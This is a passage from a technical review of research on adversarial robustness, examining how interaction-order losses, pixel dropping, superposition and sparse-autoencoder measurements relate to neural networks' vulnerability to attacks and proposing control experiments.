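### Two losses that change interaction order

Both losses use the difference between the network's outputs with fewer and with more variables visible. Let S₁ be a random set containing a share r₁ of the variables, and let S₂ be a larger set that contains S₁ and makes up a share r₂. Deng and colleagues define

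$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2) = \mathbb{E}_{S_1 \subset S_2}\left[v(S_2) - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\right]$$

The factor r₂/r₁ removes the effects of single variables. If a score had no interactions and were zero with every variable masked, showing twice as many variables would double the score on average, and Δu would be zero.

Δu gives different weights to interactions of different orders. The weight rises steadily up to about order r₁n and then falls to zero near r₂n, so for the range from 0.7n to n, roughly 70% of the total weight lies below the range. Even so, Deng and colleagues measured the interactions after training with the losses and found that the strength changed mainly inside the chosen range.

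The promoting loss computes Δu for every class, uses the results as the network's scores, and trains the network to classify correctly from them. The suppressing loss trains the network so that the same scores give every class equal probability. Deng and colleagues add one or both losses to the usual classification loss, with weights λ₁ and λ₂.

### Robust accuracy on tabular data

For the robustness test, Deng and colleagues trained two fully connected networks, the five-layer MLP-5 and the eight-layer MLP-8, on two public datasets. On Census, the networks use 12 variables describing a person to predict whether that person's income is above a threshold. On Commercial, they use 10 variables to predict whether a piece of television news footage is an advertisement. Deng and colleagues attacked the networks using PGD, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.6 on Census and 0.2 on Commercial.

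| Network | Census, MLP-5 | Census, MLP-8 | Commercial, MLP-5 | Commercial, MLP-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40% | 44.65% | 29.76% | 28.86% |
| Normal | 38.22% | 39.33% | 27.01% | 25.92% |
| Mid-order | 15.93% | 18.10% | 23.70% | 22.55% |
| High-order | 7.31% | 2.02% | 22.00% | 20.58% |

The ranking is the same in all four columns. Training for high orders lowered robustness by about 5 percentage points on Commercial and more than 30 on Census, so this training can clearly make a network more fragile. Training for low orders raised robustness by only about 3 to 5 points over normal training. Deng and colleagues report one figure per network, without the variation between training runs, so it is hard to say how reliable such small gains are.

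All 16 figures are below 50%. Both tasks have two classes, so a classifier that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time under any attack. The attack budgets are evidently so large that even the best of these networks does worse than that, and the ranking could be different at smaller budgets.

The mid-order networks also fit the explanation poorly. Deng and colleagues found that normal networks have particularly strong high-order interactions on tabular data. If those interactions caused the vulnerability, shifting the emphasis to the middle orders should have made the networks more robust, but robust accuracy on Census fell by more than half. Low-order interactions may protect a network, and the mid-order networks may have had too few of them, or the loss may have reduced robustness in some other way.

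### The cost in fitting

The same kind of training affects how closely a network fits its data. The table gives Deng and colleagues' results for AlexNet. The gap is the loss on test images minus the loss on training images.

| Network | CIFAR-10, training loss | CIFAR-10, gap | Tiny-ImageNet, training loss | Tiny-ImageNet, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.188 | 1.66 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.016 | 2.76 |
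| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.027 | 2.88 |

Low-order networks fit the training images much less closely, but their accuracy drops less on new images. In this table, high-order networks fit no better than normal ones, although Deng and colleagues also conclude that high-order networks fit best. That conclusion did hold for an MLP-8 on Commercial, where training accuracy approached 100%.

Clean accuracy rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. In the 2021 version, the low-order AlexNet scored 86.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.52% after normal training, and 58.68% on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 56.00%. Training with either loss took two to three times as long.

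The looser fit could explain the gain in robustness. Nakkiran made a network for black and white images robust just by stopping training early, without a loss that targeted interactions. A fair test would compare the low-order networks with a normal network stopped at the same training loss.

Low-order networks also make less use of an object's layout. Deng and colleagues masked the same number of cells either at random or around the border, with border masking leaving the centre of the image intact. High-order networks were much more accurate when the centre was intact, while low-order networks did about as well with random masking, and sometimes better. By contrast, Zhang and Zhu found that shuffling the pieces of an image hurt adversarially trained networks more than standard ones. The tests differ, but together they suggest that a network trained for low-order interactions is not a good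 stand-in for an adversarially trained one.

### What else the losses change

The 2025 paper describes networks trained with a single loss of weight 1. But its 16 robust accuracies are identical to those in the 2021 version, where Deng and colleagues give different settings for this test:

| Network | Promoted orders | Suppressed orders | Weight of each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0 to 0.5n | 0.6n to n | 10 |
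| Mid-order | 0.3n to 0.7n | None | 10 |
| High-order | 0.6n to n | 0 to 0.5n | 1 |

The networks therefore differ in how strongly the extra losses acted on them as well as in the orders those losses targeted.

A more serious problem arises when a range starts at 0. The factor r₂/r₁ is then undefined, so Deng and colleagues use v(S₂) − v(∅) instead, which no longer removes the effects of single variables. The high-order networks were therefore trained not to use single-variable effects or low-order interactions, and the low-order networks were encouraged to use both.

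Promoting orders 0 to 0.5n in the low-order networks amounts to training them to classify correctly with half their variables masked. Their output must therefore change little when many variables move to their average values, and networks this insensitive would probably resist attacks whatever their interactions were.

The high-order networks were trained in the opposite way, to give a confident answer from the full set of variables but reveal nothing about the class from half of them. Their output must therefore change a great deal between the two, and an attacker can exploit a steep change. The experiment thus changed both the order of the interactions and the steepness of the output. These properties can be separated, though Deng and colleagues could reply that a high-order interaction is exactly this kind of change. For example, a function that returns the smallest of 12 variables has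 only a high-order interaction, but it is no steeper than one that returns their average.

### Dropping pixels from attacked images

In their 2021 study, Ren and colleagues also altered the attacked image, leaving the network unchanged, to test whether removing high-order interactions would undo the attack. They attacked correctly classified ImageNet photographs with PGD and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. They then dropped a random share of the pixels and filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels.

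They compared this with cutout, which blanks out a single square, here covering a quarter of the image. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed cutout for altering training images, but Ren and colleagues applied it to images that had already been attacked. The table shows how many adversarial examples the network then classified correctly.

| Training | Network | Cutout | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
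|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ResNet-18 | 7.12% | 19.62% | 35.55% | 44.14% |
| Standard | ResNet-50 | 10.63% | 28.53% | 45.53% | 52.33% |
| Standard | DenseNet-161 | 11.32% | 27.16% | 46.15% | 56.35% |
| Adversarial | ResNet-18 | 23.92% | 22.46% | 33.78% | 39.18% |
| Adversarial | ResNet-50 | 24.27% | 23.23% | 35.23% | 41.54% |
| Adversarial | DenseNet-161 | 35.65% | 24.65% | 39.25% | 45.74% |

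Ren and colleagues take the results as evidence that removing high-order interactions reverses attacks. Their supporting proof shows that if a share α of the variables is masked at random, interactions above about order (1 − α)n drop out of the average output entirely. They describe the effect on lower orders as slight, but their own formula implies otherwise. For an order m below that limit, the share of its contribution that disappears is about

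$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - m/n}$$

Masking 30% of the variables removes 30% of the contribution at order 0 and 60% at order 0.5n, along with 30% of the single-variable effects. The proof also covers masking with a fixed baseline. The experiment fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, which keeps most of the picture, so it removes much less of the image's content than the formula suggests.

Dropping pixels removes part of the attack, because each dropped pixel loses its own perturbation and averaging its neighbours tends to smooth out theirs. Ren and colleagues stopped each attack at its first success, so the attacked images were probably only just misclassified, and weakening the perturbation slightly could be enough to reverse the misclassification.

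A score without interactions would behave the same way. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 on the clean image and the attack lowers that lead by 10.5. If dropping pixels cancels 30% of the perturbation's effect and leaves the picture otherwise intact, the lead rises from −0.5 to 2.65 and the network classifies the image correctly again.

This would also explain why cutout did so badly on standard networks. It removed more pixels than the 20% drop but corrected far fewer images, perhaps because the square hid part of the object and left the rest of the perturbation intact.

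The adversarially trained networks are a useful check because high-order interactions account for less of an attack's effect in them. Removing those interactions should therefore correct a smaller share of images for these networks than for standard ones. At a drop rate of 30% it did, but the difference was only 5 to 11 percentage points. At 10%, it corrected slightly more images for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 than for the standard one. A simple control would be to shrink the whole perturbation by 30% without dropping any pixels. If that corrected as many images, interactions would not be needed to explain the result.

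### Dropout during training

The idea that dropping inputs suppresses interactions comes from earlier work on dropout, a training method that switches off random units of a network at each step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, treat an interaction between two units as the sum of many patterns, each of which needs a particular set of units. Dropout suppresses large patterns most because their units are less likely to all be present at once. If each unit is kept with probability ½, a pattern that needs two units besides the interacting pair has both of them a quarter of the time, while one that needs five has all of them about 3% of the time.

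The proof that the whole interaction gets weaker assumes that most patterns have effects of the same sign. If one pattern contributes 5 and another −4, losing the second raises the total from 1 to 5. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that low-order interactions made up most of the total strength and that dropout weakened them too, so dropout does not selectively remove high-order interactions.

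They also found that samples a network had overfitted had stronger interactions than ordinary ones, and that a loss directly penalising interaction strength improved performance. These findings make it harder to interpret the robustness of Deng and colleagues' low-order networks, because a loss that weakens interactions may also reduce overfitting, and either change could make a network harder to attack.

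### Interactions within a perturbation

Interactions can also describe the attack itself. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) treats the parts of a perturbation as the players. Removing a part restores the original pixel values, so the method avoids the artificial patterns that masking creates.

They found that perturbations whose parts interacted strongly on the network under attack tended to transfer poorly to other networks. They attribute this to the perturbation being fitted too closely to one network. Penalising interactions while building the attack made it transfer better, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) adds a theoretical argument that rests on two assumptions about transfer. These results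 concern how an attack exploits a network, and leave open whether a network with different interactions would be harder to attack.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would change the order of a network's interactions and keep its other properties fixed. The comparison networks would need to be trained on the same masked inputs and end with similar training loss, clean accuracy, confidence and single-variable effects. They would also need to be equally steep around the data, which researchers could check by measuring gradients.

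Testing several strengths of the same loss would also help. Deng and colleagues trained networks on the tabular data with loss weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 and found that larger weights changed the interactions more. Attacking each of those networks would show whether larger changes in the interactions come with larger changes in robustness.

The test should include image classifiers, because the claims about adversarial training come mainly from them. It should repeat the training several times, use AutoAttack as well as PGD, and include perturbation budgets small enough that a normally trained network still beats a classifier that always gives the same answer.

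Researchers could also train a network adversarially while using the losses to keep its interactions close to those of a normally trained network. If the network still became robust, the shift toward low orders would be a side effect of adversarial training. If it learned the task but stayed vulnerable, while a control network trained with an equally strong but unrelated extra loss became robust, that would be good reason to think the shift is part of how adversarial training works.

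## Superposition and the readability of adversarially trained features

Measured interactions relate parts of an image to the network's final output and don't cover the layers in between. In research on those layers, a feature usually means a direction in the activations. Researchers have asked whether people can recognise what the features of adversarially trained networks respond to, and whether these features overlap less than those of ordinary networks.

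### Recognisable gradients and inverted images

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which pixels affect the loss most. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gradients looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those in training. The resulting images were noisy copies of the original for ordinary networks, but often looked like another class for adversarially trained ones.

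The linear game of Balcan and colleagues gives the simplest case of a readable gradient. The gradient of a linear score is the weight vector, which at equilibrium is zero on every non-robust feature.

Tsipras and colleagues call their gradient experiments exploratory. When they blended an image with its large-budget adversarial version, it changed smoothly from one class to another, much as images from generative adversarial networks do. In those networks, one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that the resemblance arises because adversarial training and generative adversarial networks both solve a min-max problem.

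Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used the same activation matching as Ilyas and colleagues. They altered a source image x₁ until its representation R, the activations of the last hidden layer, came as close as possible to that of a target image x₂:

$$\min_\delta \; \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image often still looked like the source, although the network represented it almost exactly like the target. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the altered image looked like the target, even when the target came from a class missing from the training data or the search started from random noise.

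Adversarial training makes a network insensitive to small changes, so the result might hold only very close to the source image. To check, Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the search could move from that image. In the ordinary network, the search matched the target's representation within a short distance, but in the robust network it did not come close until the limit was much larger than the one used in training.

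Engstrom and colleagues also searched for images that maximise a single activation. In the robust network, maximising a given activation produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and that pattern also appeared in the test images that activated it most. In the ordinary network, the results were mostly meaningless to people. They describe robustness as a prior, an assumption that the designer builds into training. The designer picks image changes that people ignore and trains the network not to respond to them.

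### Robustness away from natural images

Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) treat that part as a curved surface, or manifold. They split a small change to an image into a component along the surface, which leads to another plausible image, and a component that leaves the surface. They argue that gradients are recognisable when a network is less sensitive to the component that leaves the surface.

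The argument starts from an exact relationship. For small random noise u, the output f changes by about ∇f·u, so the average squared change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Noise that leaves the surface affects the output only through the part of the gradient that points off it. In the limit of small noise, therefore,

$$\frac{\text{average squared change from off-surface noise}}{\text{average squared change from all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla f_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

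If this ratio is near zero, the gradient lies along the surface, and following it turns one plausible image into another.

Srinivas and colleagues give an informal reason why robust training lowers the ratio. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface to separate the classes, but it can ignore changes off the surface without losing accuracy on natural images.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s trained to many levels of robustness. At first, more robustness reduced the networks' sensitivity off the surface but not along it. Beyond a certain level, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at an intermediate level of robustness and less so after that. This decline parallels the linear game, where a large enough budget makes every feature non-robust and leaves all the weights at zero.

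The same pattern appeared with adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a penalty on the length of the gradient. The last two involve no attacker, so a min-max objective is not necessary for recognisable gradients, which counts against the conjecture of Tsipras and colleagues. However, Srinivas and colleagues compared each gradient with the output of an image-generating diffusion model, using a similarity score based on AlexNet's activations, rather than using human judges.

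### A test with human judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could interpret individual hidden units. They showed each participant nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then asked which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered nine networks, including an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 84 random units from each network and 30 participants per unit.

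In one condition, the example images were synthesised to maximise the unit's activation. Participants did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50 than with the ordinary one, and better than with every other network except GoogLeNet. In the other condition, the examples were natural photographs. Participants did far better with these, answering about 80% correctly for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant.

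Robust training therefore makes activation maximisation a better way to inspect a unit. In an ordinary network, this method tends to produce an adversarial pattern, and a robust network has fewer such patterns to find. The results with natural photographs give little reason to think that the units themselves respond to simpler or more familiar things. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only one robust network and only single units, so directions that combine several units could still be easier to read in robust networks.

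### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, because n dimensions have room for only n directions at right angles to each other. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's activations are the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Projecting them onto the direction of feature j gives

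$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The second term is interference, the false activation of feature j by other features.

Interference is often harmless. Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions, because activating one gives the other a reading of −1, which a ReLU turns into zero. This antipodal arrangement fails only when both features are active at once. Positive overlaps also cause little trouble if features are sparse, meaning zero on most inputs. Few features then interfere at a time, and a negative bias can cancel their small combined interference.

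An attacker can make interference between features add up when it would normally cancel. Suppose a network represents 100 features as directions spread evenly over 20 dimensions, with overlaps of about ±0.2. If ten other features are active at 0.5, the interference with a given feature is typically about 0.3. An attacker who shifts each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, in the direction that matches the sign of its overlap, adds about 1, as much as the feature itself at full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise explain adversarial examples as the sum of many tiny effects.

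The advantage is smaller if the budget limits the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation. The squared overlaps of one direction with all 100, including itself, sum to 100/20 = 5. A perturbation of length ε can therefore change one reading by up to √5·ε (about 2.2ε), compared with ε if no directions overlapped.

### Toy networks under attack

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition and vulnerability affect each other. They used a toy network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

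$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The column has a length of about 1 if the network represents the feature well and about 0 if the network ignores it. The squared lengths therefore add up to roughly the number of features represented. Dividing that sum by 20 gives the number of features per dimension, and any value above 1 means superposition.

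Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks and varied how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition. They attacked the networks with a single gradient step that raised the reconstruction error and was 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed antipodal pairs, which they don't explain.

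Changing how often features are active also changes the data, so the comparison does not isolate superposition. Gorton and Lewis reply that fewer active features should make a network look more robust, because fewer ReLUs transmit the attack, but networks with fewer active features looked less robust.

Gorton and Lewis's second experiment avoided the problem by changing the training instead of the data, with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, adversarially trained networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was about half as large after adversarial training. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect this is because some arrangements of overlaps are safer than others.

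The number can also fall without the network dropping any feature. Shortening every column of W by 10% lowers it by 19%, and training against ℓ2 attacks tends to shrink weights, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' comparison with ridge regression. Counting the remaining features would show whether the network had dropped some or only shrunk its weights.

Gorton and Lewis offer an informal account of why adversarial training reduces superposition. Let I_θ(x) be the amount of interference on input x in a network with parameters θ, and let P be the distribution of the training data. Ordinary training and adversarial training would then solve, respectively,

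$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\, I_\theta(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\theta \; \max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\, I_\theta(x)$$

In the second problem, an opponent picks Q, the worst of a set of distributions unlike the training data. Superposition adds little loss on average because harmful combinations of features are rare, but it adds much more if an opponent chooses the combinations.

This account explains the direction of the effect, but by its formula a network that represented nothing would have no interference and would solve both problems perfectly. The real loss also penalises features that are missing from the reconstruction, so the learner has to balance the two penalties. The formula also omits the perturbation budget, even though in the linear game the budget determines which features are worth keeping. Gorton and Lewis present the formula as an aid to intuition and derive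 no equilibrium from it.

### Sparse autoencoders on image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of an image classifier, so researchers cannot measure their overlaps directly. They often use a sparse autoencoder instead, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s from the same collection of ImageNet networks that Ren and colleagues used. Each dictionary had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and the autoencoder could use 8, 16 or 32 of them at a time.

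With the same number of directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer that holds more overlapping features is harder to reconstruct from a few directions. They say they cannot think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error is only a proxy for overlap between features, because it also depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose a layer has 16 features at right angles to each other, all active on every input with equal variance. An autoencoder limited to eight directions misses about half of the variation. If robust training left only eight of these features active, the same autoencoder could reconstruct the layer perfectly. The error would fall from about half to zero, even though neither layer has any superposition.

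(The paper gives the layers widths of 256 to 2,048, which match a ResNet-50. Those of a ResNet-18 run from 64 to 512, so one of the two details must be wrong.)

The autoencoders also showed that, in the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351. In earlier layers the increases were much smaller, for example from 62 to 76. A single-step attack raised the number in the last group only to 128. (In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated these differences.) An attack that works through interference should activate many features, but any unusual input might do the same, so random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

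### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classifier whose features are known. Its input contains separate evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ and scores class c by projecting the result onto a direction w_c. To raise class t over class s as much as possible with a given ℓ2 budget, the attacker should choose

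$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

In the trained networks, Wₑ maps the evidence for each class to roughly the direction the network uses to score that class. The attacker therefore also changes the evidence for a third class c, in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s).

For example, suppose class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has the direction (0, 1). If class 3 lies halfway between them, at (1, 1)/√2, an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the evidence for class 3 because the product is 0. If class 3 is at (1, −1)/√2, the product is about −1.4, compared with −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2. The attacker then gains most by reducing the evidence for class 3.

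PGD's perturbations matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence about superposition because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD would follow that gradient whether or not the directions overlapped.

A better test is to vary how many classes must share each dimension. When m equalled k, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded without changing the true answer. Robust accuracy fell sharply as more classes shared each dimension (see table).

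| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but this effect seems small. With one class per dimension, and therefore no compression, going from two classes to five lowered robust accuracy by less than 7 percentage points.

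Overlaps may also explain why attacks transfer. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that different networks learn from the same data. Stevinson and colleagues also trace it to the data, but they attribute it to how the data shapes the arrangement of features inside the network.

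### The same test on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with each model compressing its final representation into a few dimensions before scoring the ten classes. For every successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how much the scores of the eight uninvolved classes should change, then compared the predictions with the changes the perturbation actually caused. The table gives the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with overlap measured as the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions.

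| Dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The prediction is most accurate where the overlaps are largest, as the theory implies. Part of this trend would appear anyway, because an attacker has fewer ways to move in a space with fewer dimensions. The average cosine between a random movement that raises one class over another and the most direct such movement is 0.64 in two dimensions but only 0.26 in ten.

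The last column counts against the idea that superposition causes most of the vulnerability. Average overlap fell by a factor of five from the first row to the last, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. As a share of clean accuracy, robust accuracy fell from 20% to about 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to show that vulnerability does not simply come from a lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with more dimensions. But reducing overlap between class directions also did not protect these networks. Overlap in the final layer seems to have more influence on which other classes an attack disturbs than on whether the attack succeeds. Earlier layers may have superposition that the experiment did not change.

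Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Two theories covered earlier support the claim that it is not necessary. The linear classifiers in Balcan and colleagues' game have no hidden layer in which features could overlap, yet an attacker can reduce their accuracy to zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the patterns are all at right angles to each other, and the harmful mixtures come from gradient descent, not from a shortage of dimensions. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures but keeps the patterns, so interference can fall while the number of features stays the same.

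### Why the toy network drops 70 features

Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network give up non-robust features. Elimadi uses Gorton and Lewis's toy network and attack, and counts a feature as dropped if its column in W is shorter than 0.01. On data where all 100 features have the same distribution, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at each of four sparsity levels. This partly answers the objection that adversarial training might only shrink the columns.

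The main experiment multiplies 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and labels the weak ones non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70 features at every sparsity level.

This result follows largely from the sizes of the features relative to the attack budget. At a sparsity of 0.8, each feature is zero in 80% of inputs. When active, a strong feature lies between 4.8 and 6, and a weak one between 0.16 and 0.2. The average input has a length of about 13, and the attack budget is a tenth of that, or about 1.3. The weak features active in a typical input have a combined length of about 0.7, so the attacker can erase all of them with roughly half the budget. The whole budget can remove at most about 27% of one active strong feature.

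In the linear game, a feature is non-robust if its mean is no larger than ε. Here the budget is more than six times the largest value a weak feature can take, so the weak features easily meet a similar condition. They also matter little to the learner, since they contribute about 0.26% of the average squared length of the input. A strong feature whose direction overlaps with a weak feature's by just 0.04 adds about 0.2 to the weak feature's reading, as much as the weak feature itself can add.

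Adversarial training still made a difference. At the two highest sparsity levels, 0.88 and 0.90, ordinary training kept all 100 features, although the threshold is so low that a column of length 0.02 would count as kept. The design includes no features of intermediate strength, so it cannot show where the cut-off lies. A more demanding experiment would spread the strengths evenly to test whether the cut-off moves with the budget, as it does in the linear game.

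The experiment with identical features fits the explanation less well. At a sparsity of 0.8, the attacker's budget is about 0.4 and an active feature is at least 0.8, so the attacker cannot erase even one. No feature is less robust than any other, yet adversarial training makes the network drop some of them. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of features, which this data does not contain. More likely, the network drops features because dropping any one removes its overlaps with all the others. If so, the effect that Gorton and Lewis found could arise without non-robust features.

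Elimadi also reports that dropped features interfere more than those the network keeps. But that comparison normalises the weights first, and the dropped features' columns have almost no length, so their directions may be mostly noise. After dropping 70 features, the network still represents 30 in 20 dimensions, so some superposition remains.

### Networks that gain features

The broadest test on trained classifiers found effects in both directions. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained sparse autoencoders on a layer and calculated the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each dictionary feature. They then computed the number of effective features from the entropy of these shares:

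$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

F is 4 when four features have equal shares, and about 1.2 when one has 97% and the others have 1% each. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units in the layer. On toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the weights.

Adversarial training raised F in some networks and lowered it in others, whereas it should lower F everywhere if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. In networks that separated two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), F rose up to twofold. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number of effective features fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers.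 The rise disappeared when Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide.

They conclude that the effect depends on how much spare capacity a network has for its task. Adversarial training adds features that help against attacks when there is plenty of spare capacity, but removes some features when there is little. Some results do not fit this explanation, including cases where a small training budget raised F and a larger one lowered it below its starting point.

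F is also a proxy, since it measures how evenly activation is spread over the dictionary and not the angles between directions. Fifty effective features in a layer of 100 units need not overlap at all, so a rise in F does not always mean more interference. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary and how the autoencoder is trained, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

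Their results can therefore be consistent with those of Gorton and Lewis. ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a ResNet-18 much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten. The two studies also measure different things, and a layer can use more features across a whole dataset while fewer are active on any one image.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that less superposition also makes robust networks easier to interpret, because each unit can then stand for a single feature. Bereska and colleagues point out that some networks gain features under adversarial training, which complicates this explanation. Recognisable gradients cannot settle the question, because Srinivas and colleagues explain them without superposition. Researchers could test the explanation by giving people Zimmermann and colleagues' task for wide and narrow robust networks and measuring F in the same layers. The results would show whether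 units become easier to recognise only where the number of features falls.

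## Do interactions describe what a network has learned?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in a network's activations, whereas Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for them in the input. The group, which also produced the ImageNet study of attacks, interprets the strongest interactions as concepts that a network has learned. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) argues that if a small set of interactions explains a network's output, each of them can count as a symbolic concept. If this interpretation is right, adversarial training changes a network's concepts when it changes the network's interactions; otherwise, the measurements only describe how the output responds to masking.

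### The effect of one exact set

The claim rests on the Harsanyi interaction, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963. It gives a number to each exact set S of input variables:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The alternating signs remove what the smaller sets contribute. In the earlier three-variable example, variable 1 alone has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1. The set {1, 2} has an effect of 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, and the full set has an effect of 6 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3. All other sets have an effect of zero, so the formula recovers the amounts 1, 2 and 3 used to build the example.

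In papers on Harsanyi interactions, "order" means the number of variables in S. Deng and colleagues use it for the number of variables in the context of a pair. Calling the first number the size of the set avoids confusion. The distinction matters because a high order in Deng and colleagues' sense does not imply a large set.

### Small sets inside high-order interactions

The output for any set of visible variables is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all its subsets. Substituting these sums into the four terms of Δv(i, j, S) shows how the two measures are related. A subset that contains neither i nor j appears in all four terms, twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign. One that contains only i appears once with each sign, and so does one that contains only j. Only the subsets with both variables remain:

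$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T \cup \{i,j\})$$

For the pair (1, 2) with variable 3 visible, this gives 2 + 3 = 5, the same value as before.

Suppose an effect depends on a pair of variables and t others. A random context of m of the n variables includes all t others with a probability of roughly (m/n)ᵗ. The interaction of order m therefore includes the pair's own effect (t = 0) in full, while the contribution from three-variable sets (t = 1) grows in proportion to m.

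This suggests a new reading of the ImageNet study, in which the high-order changes need not come from patterns that span the image. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, interactions of order 0.95n accounted for ten times as much of the attack's effect as those of order 0.1n, and in between, the share rose almost in proportion to the order. Sets of three cells would produce that pattern. In the standard network, the share rose by 75% between orders 0.9n and 0.95n alone. That would take sets of about 12 cells, which is still less than 5% of a 256-cell grid. Other mixtures could fit too, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

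### Why exact reconstruction proves nothing

Adding up the right Harsanyi interactions gives the network's exact output on every masked version of the input. Zhang's group often presents this as a sign of faithfulness, but like the earlier decomposition by order, it works for any function v. An input with n variables has 2ⁿ masked versions and 2ⁿ Harsanyi interactions, so the interactions can always be chosen to fit the outputs.

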